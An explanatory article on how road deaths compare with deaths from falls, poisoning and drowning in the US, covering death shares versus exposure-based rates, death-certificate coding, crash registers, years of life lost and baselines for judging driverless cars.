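# Comparing the risk of death from driving with other everyday risks, and what this means for judging self-driving cars

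## What is compared when driving is called dangerous

Comparisons of everyday risk usually compare road deaths with deaths from other ordinary hazards, such as falls, poisoning, drowning and fire. People use them to decide how much to worry about a car journey and, more recently, to judge driverless cars. The figures look alike because they all count deaths, but they often differ in which deaths someone chose to count and in how long people were exposed to each hazard.

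The National Safety Council, a non-profit that compiles injury statistics, estimates that accidents in the home killed about 107,800 people in the United States in 2024. Motor vehicle traffic killed 41,241, according to *Accidents or Unintentional Injuries*, a summary from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). About 2.6 people therefore died in home accidents for every one killed in traffic. Yet people commonly call driving the riskiest thing they do on a normal day. In *Aggressive driving*, an October 2023 article in the newspaper The Columbian, the police officer Sean Donaldson calls it "the most dangerous thing you'll do in your life".

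Both views can be right, because one concerns total deaths and the other concerns risk per hour. Americans aged 16 and over drive about 290 hours a year, or some 48 minutes a day, according to a figure from the motoring organisation AAA in Streetsblog USA's *How Ethical Is Your Driving?* (2017). An hour at home would be as deadly as an hour on the road if people spent only about 2.6 times as long at home as in traffic, or a little over two hours a day. People who sleep at home spend longer than that there each night, so an hour on the road is deadlier for them. This rough calculation leaves out the hours of passengers and pedestrians, whose deaths are in the traffic total, but adding those hours would not come near to closing the gap.

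Donaldson still claims more than this arithmetic shows. An average hour on the road is more likely to kill than an average hour at home, but the home average combines sleep with work on ladders and roofs. In *Motor Vehicle Occupant Fatality Risk Based on Person-Time Exposed*, a report for the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, Morris (2015) explains that such averages mislead because a very dangerous activity that takes up little time barely affects them. Aviation averages have the same problem, since the danger of a crash peaks in night take-offs and landings on instruments, which make up a small part of all flying time. An hour on a wet roof may well be more dangerous than an hour of driving, but an average for all time at home could not show this.

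### Shares, rates and exposure

A *share of deaths* is the number of deaths from one cause divided by all deaths in a stated group. Traffic accounted for 21 percent of the 197,449 unintentional injury deaths that the CDC counted in 2024. (Unintentional injury is the official term for accidents; it includes most drug overdoses and excludes suicide and homicide.) Epidemiologists call this measure proportionate mortality, and *Measures of Risk*, a lesson from the CDC's epidemiology textbook, warns that it is not a rate, because it is divided by the number of deaths, not the number of people. In the textbook's example, accidents made up 4.3 percent of all US deaths in 2003, but 21.6 percent of deaths between the ages of 25 and 44. Adults of that age seldom die of heart disease, cancer or stroke, so accidents make up more of a much smaller total, even though their accident risk was not five times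 that of everyone else.

A cause's share of deaths can also change when the number of deaths from that cause does not. The National Safety Council estimates that accidental deaths away from both work and the road fell from 175,300 in 2023 to 152,300 in 2024. If road deaths had been 41,241 in both years, that fall alone would have raised the road's share of accidental deaths from about 19 to 21 percent, and reporters could have written that driving was becoming a bigger cause of death.

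A *death rate* is deaths divided by *exposure*, the amount of opportunity for harm, which can be measured in people, hours, miles or trips. Morris gives the general formula as risk = adverse events / exposure. Deaths can rise while the risk per hour stays flat, because exposure can grow. *You Complain That Your Commute Is Killing You, But It Really Could*, an article on Cars.com, reports that AAA researchers found the time Americans spend in cars had grown by 8 percent in five years, to 70 billion hours a year. At a constant risk per hour, that increase would raise deaths by 8 percent.

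Official tables mostly divide deaths by population, which doesn't settle whether home or the road is more dangerous, because dividing both totals by the same number cannot change their order. In 2024, traffic killed 12.1 people per 100,000 and home accidents killed 31.7, again a ratio of 2.6. The order can change only when the two totals are divided by different amounts of exposure. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, everyone cooks for 500 hours a year and 1,000 residents each ride horses for 100 hours a year.

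| | Cooking | Horse riding |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 10 | 2 |
| Share of the town's 40 accidental deaths | 25% | 5% |
| Deaths per 100,000 residents | 10 | 2 |
| Exposure in person-hours | 50 million | 100,000 |
| Deaths per million person-hours | 0.2 | 20 |

Cooking kills five times as many people in this town as riding does, but riding is a hundred times as deadly per person-hour (one person exposed for one hour). A fire officer planning a safety campaign needs the total deaths, while a resident thinking of taking up riding needs the hourly rate.

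The reversal also occurs in real statistics. Morris found a US government web page that divided deaths by the whole population and so put the risk of death from motor vehicles at 13 times the risk from motorcycles. Few people ride motorcycles, and those who do ride them for few hours. Dividing by time on the road would have shown motorcycles to be much riskier. A ranking by miles or trips can differ from one by hours.

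Rates for single activities are usually tiny fractions, which people find hard to read. In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, Howard (1989) proposed measuring them in *micromorts*, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. In the invented town, an hour of riding carries a risk of 20 micromorts and an hour of cooking carries 0.2. To give patients a sense of scale for medical risks, Howard noted that Americans at the time faced about 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles. The CDC's traffic rate for 2024 converts to 121, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same deaths.

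The micromort measures the chance of death but does not specify the exposure, so a figure in micromorts means little without "per hour", "per year" or "per event". Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* puts a marathon at seven micromorts. That is about three weeks of traffic risk for the average American, but the runner faces it within a few hours.

### Causes, places and activities

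Suppose a man falls from a ladder while cleaning his gutter at home and dies. His death is classified by cause as a fall, by place as a home accident and by activity as gutter cleaning. Lists of "everyday risks" tend to mix these classifications, with falls on one line, home accidents on the next and driving on a third.

Mixing figures sorted by cause with figures sorted by place leads to double counting. The CDC, which sorts by cause, counted 48,308 deaths from falls in 2024. The National Safety Council, which sorts by place, estimates that 32,500 people died of falls at home, and it includes them in its total of 107,800 deaths from home accidents. Anyone who adds "falls" to "home accidents" therefore counts most of the falls twice. *A Comparison of Risk*, an older table from the US Department of Transportation, also has overlapping categories. It lists deaths involving large trucks separately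 and also includes them in the figure for motor vehicles.

Some categories combine place and cause. The National Safety Council's "home and community" class covers every accidental death except those at work and those involving motor vehicles on streets and highways. It held 77 percent of all preventable injury deaths in 2024, but because it includes everything left over from the other classes, its size is a poor measure of how dangerous it is to be in a home or a park.

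Driving is an activity, but the death count given for it usually covers everyone killed in traffic crashes, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. By Morris's figures, about 70 percent of the people killed in crashes from 2008 to 2012 were occupants of motor vehicles other than motorcycles. Dividing all traffic deaths by the hours people spend in cars therefore overstates the danger to the people inside them. Leaving out the other deaths, however, omits a good part of the harm that cars do. The right count depends on whether the subject is the traveller's own risk or the risk to everyone.

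The way deaths are classified also limits which rates anyone can calculate. The hours people spend at home or driving can be measured, but nobody spends hours "falling" or "being poisoned", so a list of causes can be used to calculate little more than deaths per 100,000 people. Comparing risks per hour requires deaths to be grouped by place or activity, and death certificates group them mainly by cause.

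### Driverless cars and supervised assistance

A *driverless car* is a car whose automated system does all the driving in a defined area without needing a person to supervise it. Many cars on sale can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches, but they do not meet this definition because a human driver has to watch the road throughout.

The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of driving automation. At Levels 0 to 2 the human drives, with varying amounts of help. At Level 3 the system drives but can require the person to take over. At Level 4 it drives under limited conditions without needing anyone to take over, and at Level 5 it would do so anywhere. The driverless cars in the definition above are Level 4. The standard also counts Level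 3 as automated driving, but Level 3 cars fall outside the definition above because someone has to be ready to take the wheel.

SAE assigns levels by the role the design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so one vehicle can operate at several levels during a single trip. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, states on its website that no vehicle on sale in the United States is self-driving. It says states allow a limited number of self-driving vehicles on public streets for testing, research and pilot programmes.

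Any comparison of deaths needs to distinguish Level 2 cars, which a driver supervises, from driverless cars. When a Level 2 car crashes, the record reflects both the car's performance and the driver's supervision, and people supervise machines badly. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an online essay, describes how even trained operators lose attention after watching reliable automation for a fairly short time, then come to trust it too much and react late when something goes wrong. Supervised cars could therefore have a poor record while driverless cars have a good one, or the other way round. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of both kinds, so a count of "self-driving crashes" that combines them doesn't show how either kind of car performs.

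### Three questions that road deaths are used to answer

People cite road deaths when they argue about whether driverless cars reduce those deaths, whether the risk they pose is acceptable, and how much they would improve a population's health. Each argument needs a *baseline*, a level of risk to compare with the cars' record. A baseline that suits one question can mislead on another.

Whether driverless cars reduce road deaths is a question about cause and effect. The natural baseline is the number of people who would have died if humans had driven instead, on the same roads and at the same times of day. The strongest argument for comparing driverless cars with human driving is that they would replace it. The 107,800 deaths at home are irrelevant here, because a change in that number would not affect how well the software drives. A lower death rate per mile is not enough to show that driverless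 cars reduce deaths, because the total also depends on how many miles people travel. If driverless cars halved the rate and people travelled twice as far in response, as many people would die as before.

Deciding whether the risk of driving is acceptable means judging what people may fairly impose on themselves and others. People often do this by comparing a risk with those of daily life. Howard's use of motor vehicle deaths to put medical risks in perspective is an early example. Research ethicists have tried the same method on trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, a 2026 paper on such trials, reports that there is no universally agreed numerical threshold. It discusses a "1 percent standard" that the ethicist David Resnik derived from the risks of medical procedures, activities and occupations, but finds the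 derivation opaque. The fact that people live with a risk is also weak evidence that the risk is acceptable. They may put up with road deaths because they need to get to work and see no other way to get there. In that case, the current death rate would be a sound baseline for measuring improvement, but it would be doubtful as a guide to how much danger a new technology may bring.

Deaths at home do belong in the comparison when the question is the wider one of how much driverless cars would improve a population's health. Preventing every traffic death in 2024 would have removed about a fifth of accidental deaths, and accidents rank third among causes of death in the United States. Traffic deaths carry more weight in a count of years of life lost, meaning the years that the dead could have expected to live, than in a count of deaths, because they include more young people. Traffic was the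 leading cause of injury death between the ages of 5 and 24, according to CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024*, while 43,020 of the 48,308 fatal falls happened to people aged 65 or over. The health question also includes deaths that crash records don't contain, such as those from heart disease among people who sit for much of the day. A comparison between software and human drivers omits all of those deaths, even if it carefully matches the roads and hours.

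## How deaths from falls, poisoning, drowning and driving are counted

US counts of deaths from falls, poisoning and drowning come from death certificates, as does one of the two national counts of road deaths. A doctor, coroner or medical examiner completes the medical section of the certificate. Part I lists the chain of conditions that led to the death, Part II lists other conditions that contributed, and a separate box is for describing how any injury occurred. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the branch of the CDC that compiles death records, then converts the wording into codes from the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10).

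### From the certificate to the table

NCHS ranks causes by the *underlying cause of death*, which is the disease that started the chain of events leading to death or, if an injury started it, the event that caused the injury. For the man who fell from a ladder while cleaning his gutter, Part I might read "bleeding in the brain, due to fractured skull, due to fall from ladder". The underlying cause is the fall, coded W11, and a separate code records that it happened at home. The bleeding and the fracture are also recorded, but they don't affect which line of the table his death is counted in.

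Each ICD-10 code for an external cause of death records both how the injury happened and whether it was intended. The *External Cause of Injury Mortality Matrix for ICD-10* lists accidental falls under W00 to W19, suicide by jumping under X80, a fatal push under Y01 and a fall of unknown intent under Y30. Poisoning and drowning also have separate codes for each intent. The certifier's judgement of intent therefore decides whether a death is counted as an accident. That judgement can be close to a guess when someone took an overdose alone and left no note.

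Deaths that occur weeks after an injury are harder to code. Suppose a woman of 84 breaks her hip in a fall, becomes bedridden and dies of pneumonia six weeks later. If her doctor writes "pneumonia, due to hip fracture, due to fall", her death is counted as a fall. If the doctor mentions the fracture but not the fall, her death is coded X59, "exposure to unspecified factor", and is counted as an accident but not as a fall. If the doctor writes only "pneumonia", the accident does not appear in the national tables.

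The CDC list of injury deaths for 2024 includes 4,534 accidental deaths of unspecified cause, 3,541 of them among people 65 or over. If all 3,541 had died from falls, the number of fatal falls in that age group would be about 8 percent higher than the published number. No similar upper limit can be calculated for the pneumonia cases, because the tables don't identify them.

Changes in the coding rules can also shift the totals. The United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 with its 1999 data, and statisticians coded one set of deaths under both systems to compare them. The National Safety Council's *Selected Unintentional Injury Code Groupings* gives the ratio of the new count to the old as 0.997 for drowning, 0.975 for motor vehicle accidents and only 0.84 for falls. The ratio for falls was lower largely because ICD-9 had counted a fracture of unknown cause as a fall. A chart that spans the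 1999 switch without correcting for it would therefore show fatal falls dropping by about a sixth because of the new coding rules.

### The register of fatal crashes

The second national count of road deaths comes from a register that NHTSA has run since 1975. According to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System*, the register includes a crash if it involves a motor vehicle on a road customarily open to the public and someone dies of it within 30 days. The Alaska Department of Transportation's *FARS Criteria* gives the limit as 720 hours and adds that the death must result directly from the crash and not from deliberate intent. The vehicle doesn't need a driver. A van left in a traffic lane during rush hour counts as "in transport", and so does an empty car that starts to roll from the shoulder.

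Analysts in each state build the register from police reports, driver and vehicle records, toxicology results and death certificates. They code more than 170 items of information, so the register holds far more detail about the vehicles, the road and the drivers than a death certificate does. Its main weakness is that it leaves out people who die of their injuries more than 30 days after a crash. When Streetsblog asked why, NHTSA cited an estimate that 98 percent of those who die in crashes do so within 30 days, and the need for everyone who uses the data to use the same definition (*When Victims Die More Than 30 Days After a Crash*, Streetsblog, 2024).

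The two systems and their variants give at least three totals for 2024.

| Count | Deaths in 2024 | Places included | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Safety Council, motor vehicle deaths | 42,789 | Public roads, driveways, car parks and other private land | One year |
| CDC, motor vehicle traffic deaths | 41,241 | Public roads | One year |
| NHTSA's register | 39,254 | Public roads | 30 days |

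The top figure comes from the National Safety Council's *Age and Cause*. The bottom one comes from *Fatality Facts 2024*, a summary of the register by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

The National Safety Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates* attributes the differences to place and time. Deaths off the public highway number 900 to 1,900 a year, and the gap of 1,548 between the top two totals is within that range. Deaths after the thirtieth day number 800 to 1,000 a year, which agrees with NHTSA's 98 percent. But they account for only about half of the 1,987-death difference between the CDC's total and the register's. Some of the rest may come from vague death certificates. In the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' code list, a pedestrian's death counts as traffic even under codes that leave open whether the crash happened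 on a public road.

The 5 percent gap matters little for judging whether driving is dangerous, but the time limit matters a good deal when comparing driving with falls. The woman with the broken hip died after six weeks, so a 30-day rule would exclude her and many people like her from the count of deaths from falls. For a fair comparison, both figures should come from death certificates.

### The 2024 figures

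The table uses the CDC's counts from death certificates. The CDC publishes the rates for the three largest causes and for the total. The other rates are the CDC's counts divided by a population of 340.1 million.

| Cause of accidental death, 2024 | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people | Share of accidental deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 75,761 | 22.3 | 38.4% |
| Falls | 48,308 | 14.2 | 24.5% |
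| Motor vehicle traffic | 41,241 | 12.1 | 20.9% |
| Suffocation, including choking | 7,642 | 2.2 | 3.9% |
| Drowning | 4,540 | 1.3 | 2.3% |
| Unspecified | 4,534 | 1.3 | 2.3% |
| All other accidents | 15,423 | 4.5 | 7.8% |
| Total | 197,449 | 58.1 | 100% |

Poisoning, falls and traffic together account for 84 percent of the total. Drowning and fire, which are often listed with driving as everyday dangers, cause far fewer deaths.

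Fatal accidents at home are even less varied. The National Safety Council estimates that 58,300 people died of poisoning at home in 2024 and 32,500 died of falls there, leaving about 17,000 home deaths from all other causes. None of those causes accounted for more than 3 percent of the home total. Home accidents kill 2.6 times as many people as traffic does, mainly because of poisoning. Without poisoning, the home total drops to 49,500, or 1.2 times the traffic total.

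Some published figures conflict. The National Safety Council reports 4,201 drownings for 2024, 339 fewer than the CDC, probably because it leaves out drownings in boating accidents. It also reports 47,026 fatal falls for that year, at a rate of 14.0 per 100,000 people. That rate is correct if the deaths are divided by the 2023 population, but not the 2024 population, so the number of deaths is probably from 2023.

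### What the categories contain

Nearly all accidental poisoning deaths are drug overdoses. The National Safety Council's *Drug Overdoses* counts 72,697 of them in 2024, or 96 percent of the category. The other 3,000 or so deaths were from alcohol, gases, pesticides and all other poisons. Opioids were involved in 51,088 of the overdoses, and fentanyl-type drugs in 45,917. The totals for separate drugs add up to more than the number of deaths because certifiers often list several drugs for one person.

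The poisoning rate of 22.3 per 100,000 greatly overstates the danger for someone who doesn't use illicit drugs or strong painkillers, because a minority of the population bears most of the risk. Drunk or reckless drivers also raise the average death rate from driving, but a sober driver can still die in a crash that someone else causes, while other people's drug use seldom poisons someone who takes none.

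Certifiers may also misjudge whether an overdose was an accident. In 2024, they classified 92 percent of the 79,384 overdose deaths as accidents and the rest as suicides, homicides or deaths of undetermined intent. Even if several thousand of the deaths classified as accidents were suicides, poisoning would still rank first.

About 89 percent of the people who died of falls in 2024 were 65 or over, and Newsday reports that more than half of the older people who died of falls in 2023 were at least 85. According to USAFacts' *Why have death rates from accidental falls tripled?*, the death rate from falls rises by 9 to 10 percent with each year of age from about 40, so it doubles every seven or eight years. The national rate of 14.2 per 100,000 therefore overstates the risk to a healthy adult of 45, because it mostly reflects deaths among people around twice that age.

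How certifiers record these deaths also affects the total. *Nonfatal and Fatal Falls Among Adults Aged ≥65 Years*, a CDC study, found that the death rate from falls among older people in 2021 ranged from 30.7 per 100,000 in Alabama to 176.5 in Wisconsin. Certifiers in some states are probably much more likely than those in others to attribute a death to a fall. Wisconsin has more ice, and its older residents may differ in age and health, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a nearly sixfold gap.

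The same doubt applies to the rise in fatal falls since 2000. Ageing explains part of it, since the share of the population over 65 grew from 12.4 to 17.6 percent by 2023, but USAFacts reports a 2.4-fold increase even after adjusting for age. Experts told Newsday that one reason may be a better understanding of how falls contribute to deaths.

Emergency department visits offer a partial check on death counts, because they don't depend on how death certificates are worded. The National Safety Council's *Older Adult Falls* reports that over about ten years, deaths from falls among older people rose by 51 percent and emergency visits for falls by 38 percent. The older population grew by 28 percent over a similar period, according to the Council's *Older Drivers*, so visits per older person rose by about 8 percent and deaths by about 18 percent. Some of the increase in injuries therefore looks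 real. Deaths could have risen faster either because they were recorded more fully or because the people falling were frailer.

Drowning is known as a danger to small children, and Clemens, Moreland and colleagues (2024), in *Vital Signs*, found the highest drowning rates among children aged 1 to 4. In 2024 the rate at that age was about 3.3 per 100,000, roughly two and a half times the national average. But those children accounted for only 492 of the 4,540 drowning deaths that year, while about 1,740 of the dead were 55 or over. Small children stand out because they seldom die of other causes and because there are far fewer of them than adults.

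IIHS counts 58 percent of the people killed in the 2024 traffic register as occupants of passenger vehicles, 18 percent as pedestrians, 16 percent as motorcyclists and 3 percent as cyclists. About 22,800 people died inside cars, vans, pickups and other passenger vehicles, fewer than the 32,500 who died of falls at home. *Quick Facts 2024*, a summary of the register, lists 6,228 motorcyclist deaths, more than all the drownings in the CDC's table.

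### How age and time change the ranking

The national ranking of poisoning, then falls, then traffic holds in none of the age groups in the CDC's list.

| Age | Poisoning | Falls | Traffic | Drowning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 84 | – | 354 | 518 |
| 5–14 | 62 | – | 742 | 259 |
| 15–24 | 3,426 | – | 6,732 | 502 |
| 25–34 | 13,699 | 303 | 7,071 | 515 |
| 35–44 | 19,607 | 690 | 6,364 | 543 |
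| 45–54 | 16,069 | 1,152 | 5,147 | 463 |
| 55–64 | 15,401 | 2,954 | 5,640 | – |
| 65 and over | 7,406 | 43,020 | 9,191 | – |

A dash means that the cause was not among the ten most common causes of injury death at that age. Subtracting the deaths at ages 25 and over from the totals leaves 189 fatal falls among people under 25.

Among the causes in this table, drowning kills the most children under five, though suffocation, which the table omits, kills more infants. Traffic is the leading cause from ages 5 to 24, poisoning from 25 to 64, and falls from 65 onward. Falls rank second in the national total, above traffic, only because they kill so many very old people. Parents of teenagers are therefore right to worry more about car crashes than falls, while 85-year-olds are right to worry more about falls.

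In the National Safety Council's death rates by single year of age, poisoning peaks at 46.0 deaths per 100,000 at age 43. Falls overtake both poisoning and motor vehicles at age 70, and their rate reaches 757.6 at age 98. The motor vehicle rate peaks twice, at 16.3 at age 29 and at 28.7 at age 87. Old people therefore die on the road at a higher rate than young adults do, but this risk looks small next to their risk of dying from a fall.

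Motor vehicle crashes were the leading cause of accidental death in the United States until 2011, when poisoning overtook them, according to the National Safety Council's *Top 10 Preventable Injuries*. Poisoning has ranked first every year since 2013, and falls moved into second place in 2022. The ranking changed mainly because poisoning and falls killed more people. The National Safety Council's *Historical Deaths by Cause* shows that between 1999 and 2024, deaths from poisoning in homes and communities rose by 522 percent and those from falls by 283 percent.

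The National Safety Council reports that the death rate from home accidents fell from 25 per 100,000 people in 1928 to 8.6 in 1990, then rose to 31.7 in 2024. Overdoses and falls among old people caused most of the rise, so little of it can have come from worse stairs or wiring.

Poisoning deaths then fell by 24 percent, from roughly 100,000 in 2023 to 75,761 in 2024. That drop of about 24,000 is more than half the number of traffic deaths in a year. NCHS's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026) reports that the age-adjusted overdose rate, which includes suicides and deaths of other intents, fell by 26.2 percent. The decline was steepest among people aged 15 to 24, at 37.0 percent, while the rate for those aged 65 and over fell by only 8.8 percent.

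If poisoning deaths kept declining at the 2024 pace, they would drop below the current number of deaths from falls after two more years, and below the current number of traffic deaths after three. Early figures for 2025 suggest a slower decline. In *Mortality in the United States*, Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026) give a provisional total of 184,265 accidental deaths, about 7 percent below 2024. They expect the final number to be higher because accidental deaths take longer to report.

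### Years of life lost

A count of deaths gives the same weight to a student who dies in a crash and a woman of 90 who dies after a fall. A count of years of life lost does not:

years of life lost = sum over all ages of (deaths at that age × average years remaining at that age)

The years remaining come from a life table. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) follows an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns who face the death rates of 2024 at every age. Of 100,000 boys, 98,783 reach age 20, and together they live another 5,668,761 years, an average of 57.4 years each. For men and women combined, the average at age 20 is 59.7 more years.

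The calculation below treats everyone who died under 25 as 20 years old, and everyone in a ten-year age group as being at its midpoint. The CDC's list puts everyone over 65 in one group. The calculation assumes that traffic victims in this group died at 75, with a remaining life expectancy of 12.5 years, and that fall victims died at 85, with 6.7 years remaining, because more than half of the fall victims in the group were at least 85.

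| Age at death | Years remaining | Traffic deaths | Years lost to traffic | Fall deaths | Years lost to falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 59.7 | 7,828 | 467,000 | 189 | 11,000 |
| 25–34 | 50.3 | 7,071 | 356,000 | 303 | 15,000 |
| 35–44 | 41.0 | 6,364 | 261,000 | 690 | 28,000 |
| 45–54 | 32.0 | 5,147 | 165,000 | 1,152 | 37,000 |
| 55–64 | 23.6 | 5,640 | 133,000 | 2,954 | 70,000 |
| 65 and over | 12.5 for traffic, 6.7 for falls | 9,191 | 115,000 | 43,020 | 288,000 |
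| Total | | 41,241 | 1,497,000 | 48,308 | 450,000 |

Falls killed about 7,000 more people than traffic did, but traffic deaths accounted for more than three times as many lost years of life. People killed in traffic lost an average of 36 years each, compared with 9 for people killed by falls. The assumption about older people does not change which total is larger. If every older person who died of a fall had been exactly 65, with 19.7 years left, falls would have accounted for about a million lost years, compared with a million and a half for traffic.

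The same method gives about 2.7 million years of life lost to poisoning, which still ranks first, and roughly 167,000 to drowning. Drowning causes less than a tenth as many deaths as falls but more than a third as many lost years.

These totals assume that each person who died would otherwise have lived as long as the average person their age. Many people who die of falls were already frail, and many who die of overdoses had illnesses or addictions that would have shortened their lives, so the method probably overstates the years lost to both. Correcting for health would put traffic further ahead of falls in years lost and closer behind poisoning.

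The measure is also open to a moral objection, because it counts the death of a 20-year-old about nine times as much as the death of an 85-year-old. People who think every death matters equally will prefer the plain count, but a health department that wants to add years to the population's lives has good reason to use the weighted one. Neither measure includes injuries that people survive. Falls caused 35 percent of emergency visits for non-fatal accidental injuries in 2023, compared with 9 percent for people hurt inside motor vehicles, according to the National Safety Council.

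## Dividing deaths by people, miles, hours or trips

Transport agencies have not settled on one measure of exposure for calculating death rates. *Develop common denominators for safety measures*, an outline for a research project from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, describes how practice varies among US agencies. NHTSA mostly divides deaths by vehicle-miles, while the programmes for private flying and recreational boating mostly just count deaths because they lack reliable exposure figures. Researchers who study pedestrians also use different measures from one another. The Federal Highway Administration lists several, including hours walked, miles walked, trips and the number of traffic lanes people cross.

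### Morris's formulas

Morris treats deaths per person-hour as the basic risk and argues that the other usual transport rates multiply or divide it by something else. For example, person-miles equal person-hours times average speed, so deaths per person-mile equal deaths per person-hour divided by average speed.

| Deaths divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| Person-hours | risk |
| Person-miles | risk ÷ speed |
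| Vehicle-hours | risk × people per vehicle |
| Vehicle-miles | risk × people per vehicle ÷ speed |
| Population | risk × hours of exposure per person |
| Registered vehicles | risk × person-hours per registered vehicle |
| Licensed drivers | risk × person-hours per licensed driver |
| Trips | risk × hours per trip |

Suppose 0.3 people die per million hours people spend in cars. If the cars average 30 mph, 0.01 people die per million miles. If everyone spends an hour a day in a car, about 11 people in every 100,000 die each year. All three figures describe the same danger, but different changes affect them. When two colleagues who used to drive separately start sharing a car, occupant deaths per vehicle-mile go up, although neither of them is in more danger.

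Morris's example of a misleading rate per head is the government web page that ranked motor vehicles as riskier than motorcycles. Figures in Savage's *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation* (2013) show how such a ranking can arise. Between 2000 and 2009, 301,399 people died in cars and light trucks and 41,467 died on motorcycles, so a rate per head makes cars and light trucks look about seven times as dangerous. But people travelled 212 times as far in them, so motorcycling was 29 times as deadly per mile. *Select Risk Factors Associated with Causes of Motorcycle Crashes*, a report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, gives a ratio of nearly 28 for 2016.

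The motorcycle example is a good argument against rates per head, but not against rates per mile, which correct the error as well as rates per hour do. Morris objects to rates per mile with another example, in which one car travels at 50 mph and another at 100 mph. The people in the faster car are in more danger each minute. If their risk per hour is one and a half times as high, their risk per mile is only three-quarters of the risk in the slower car, because they cover twice the distance. If their hourly risk were double, the two cars would be equally safe per mile. Morris calls both results absurd and adds the case of space travellers, whose risk per mile would keep falling as they accelerated towards the speed of light.

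### When a journey has to be made anyway

These results look less absurd to someone who has to travel 100 miles. The trip takes two hours at 50 mph and one hour at 100 mph. If the faster car is one and a half times as deadly per hour, the traveller's chance of dying on the way is a quarter lower in the faster car. The rate per mile gives the right answer for this traveller, and the rate per hour gives the wrong one. Morris compares the two cars over equal times, but a traveller with a fixed destination has to compare them over equal distances. (On a real road, 100 mph would probably be worse on both measures, since crashes become both more frequent and more severe as speed rises.)

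The Department of Transportation's *A Comparison of Risk* recommends deaths per passenger-mile as a basic measure for comparing modes of transport. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, in an older account of its tables, said it chose each measure according to how the danger arises. It divided road deaths by vehicle-miles because exposure to danger on the road is roughly proportional to distance. For airlines it preferred departures, since most crashes happen during take-off and landing. A 3,000-mile flight has one take-off and one landing, just like a 300-mile flight, so measuring exposure by miles or hours exaggerates the extra danger of the longer flight.

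Trips are also the better unit when the destination can change. Someone choosing between a nearby shop and a distant one needs to know the risk of each whole trip, because a trip ten times as long can be riskier even if its risk per mile is lower. Halperin and Redman (1993), in *Route Fatality Risk as a Measure of Travel Death Risk*, proposed measuring the risk of an entire route, which also accounts for journeys that mix motorways and town streets.

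The best argument for measuring risk per hour comes from people's travel habits. *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode* (Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw, 2012) cites surveys from many countries in which people travel for about an hour a day, whatever mix of transport they use. If that holds, people who get a faster way of travelling will go further rather than spend less time travelling, so their yearly risk will depend on the risk per hour. Hours are also the only one of these units that works for comparing travel with being at home, where people cover almost no distance.

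The choice of unit can affect policy on older drivers. In *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, Rolison and Moutari (2017) divided US driver deaths from 2002 to 2012 by trips, hours and miles. Male drivers aged 70 and over had 30 percent more deaths per trip than those in their sixties, 44 percent more per hour and 73 percent more per mile. The older men made almost as many trips, but their trips were shorter and slower. A licensing authority that looked only at miles would therefore see a much steeper rise in danger with age than one that looked at trips.

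Rolison and Moutari proposed measuring exposure as minutes per mile multiplied by the number of trips, because slow, short trips mostly take place on town streets, which have more junctions. On that measure the increase among men shrinks to 9 percent. A serious weakness is that two people who make the same number of trips at the same speed get the same exposure, even if one drives two miles per trip and the other drives twenty. The 9 percent is therefore weak evidence that age adds little danger, though the results do show that mileage alone exaggerates that danger.

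### Cars, buses, aircraft and lifts

In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) calculated death rates per mile and per hour for several kinds of US transport. The rates below count only deaths of people in or on the vehicle, from 2008 to 2017 (1997 to 2010 for lifts). Goodall estimated the hours from distances and average speeds, and for lifts assumed a ride of 45 feet in 20 seconds.

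| | Deaths per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles | 20.27 | 496.6 |
| Passenger cars | 0.28 | 7.9 |
| Lifts | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| Passenger rail | 0.034 | 0.8 |
| Commercial aircraft | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Buses | 0.015 | 0.18 |

Per mile, bus passengers died at about 15 times the rate of airline passengers, but per hour they died at about a third of the airline rate. The difference arises because the average bus in the data moved at only 11.4 mph, so its passengers covered far fewer miles in an hour than airline passengers did. For a journey across the country, the rate per mile is the relevant one because the distance is fixed, and it favours the plane. However, a figure for slow city buses is a poor guide to the risk on a long-distance coach.

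Lifts also look more dangerous than cars per mile but much safer per hour. The rate per mile is no use to someone deciding whether to take a lift, because nobody chooses between a mile by lift and a mile by car, and a mile in a lift amounts to more than a hundred rides of the length Goodall assumed.

Goodall's rate for cars is probably too low. Savage found 0.73 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in cars and light trucks between 2000 and 2009, which is 2.6 times Goodall's figure, although their rates for motorcycles are close. Roads became safer between the two periods, but not by enough to explain the difference. At Goodall's average car speed of 27.8 mph, Savage's rate comes to about 0.20 deaths per million hours. Goodall's table gives 0.08 per million hours for all car occupants, but Morris found 0.09 even for women in their forties on Thursdays. One possible explanation is that Goodall's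 deaths leave out people in pickups and sports utility vehicles while the mileage includes some of those vehicles. With Savage's rate, cars and lifts have the same death rate per mile, and cars are about 18 times as deadly per hour. Buses and aircraft still switch order between the two measures, since neither of their rates depends on the one for cars.

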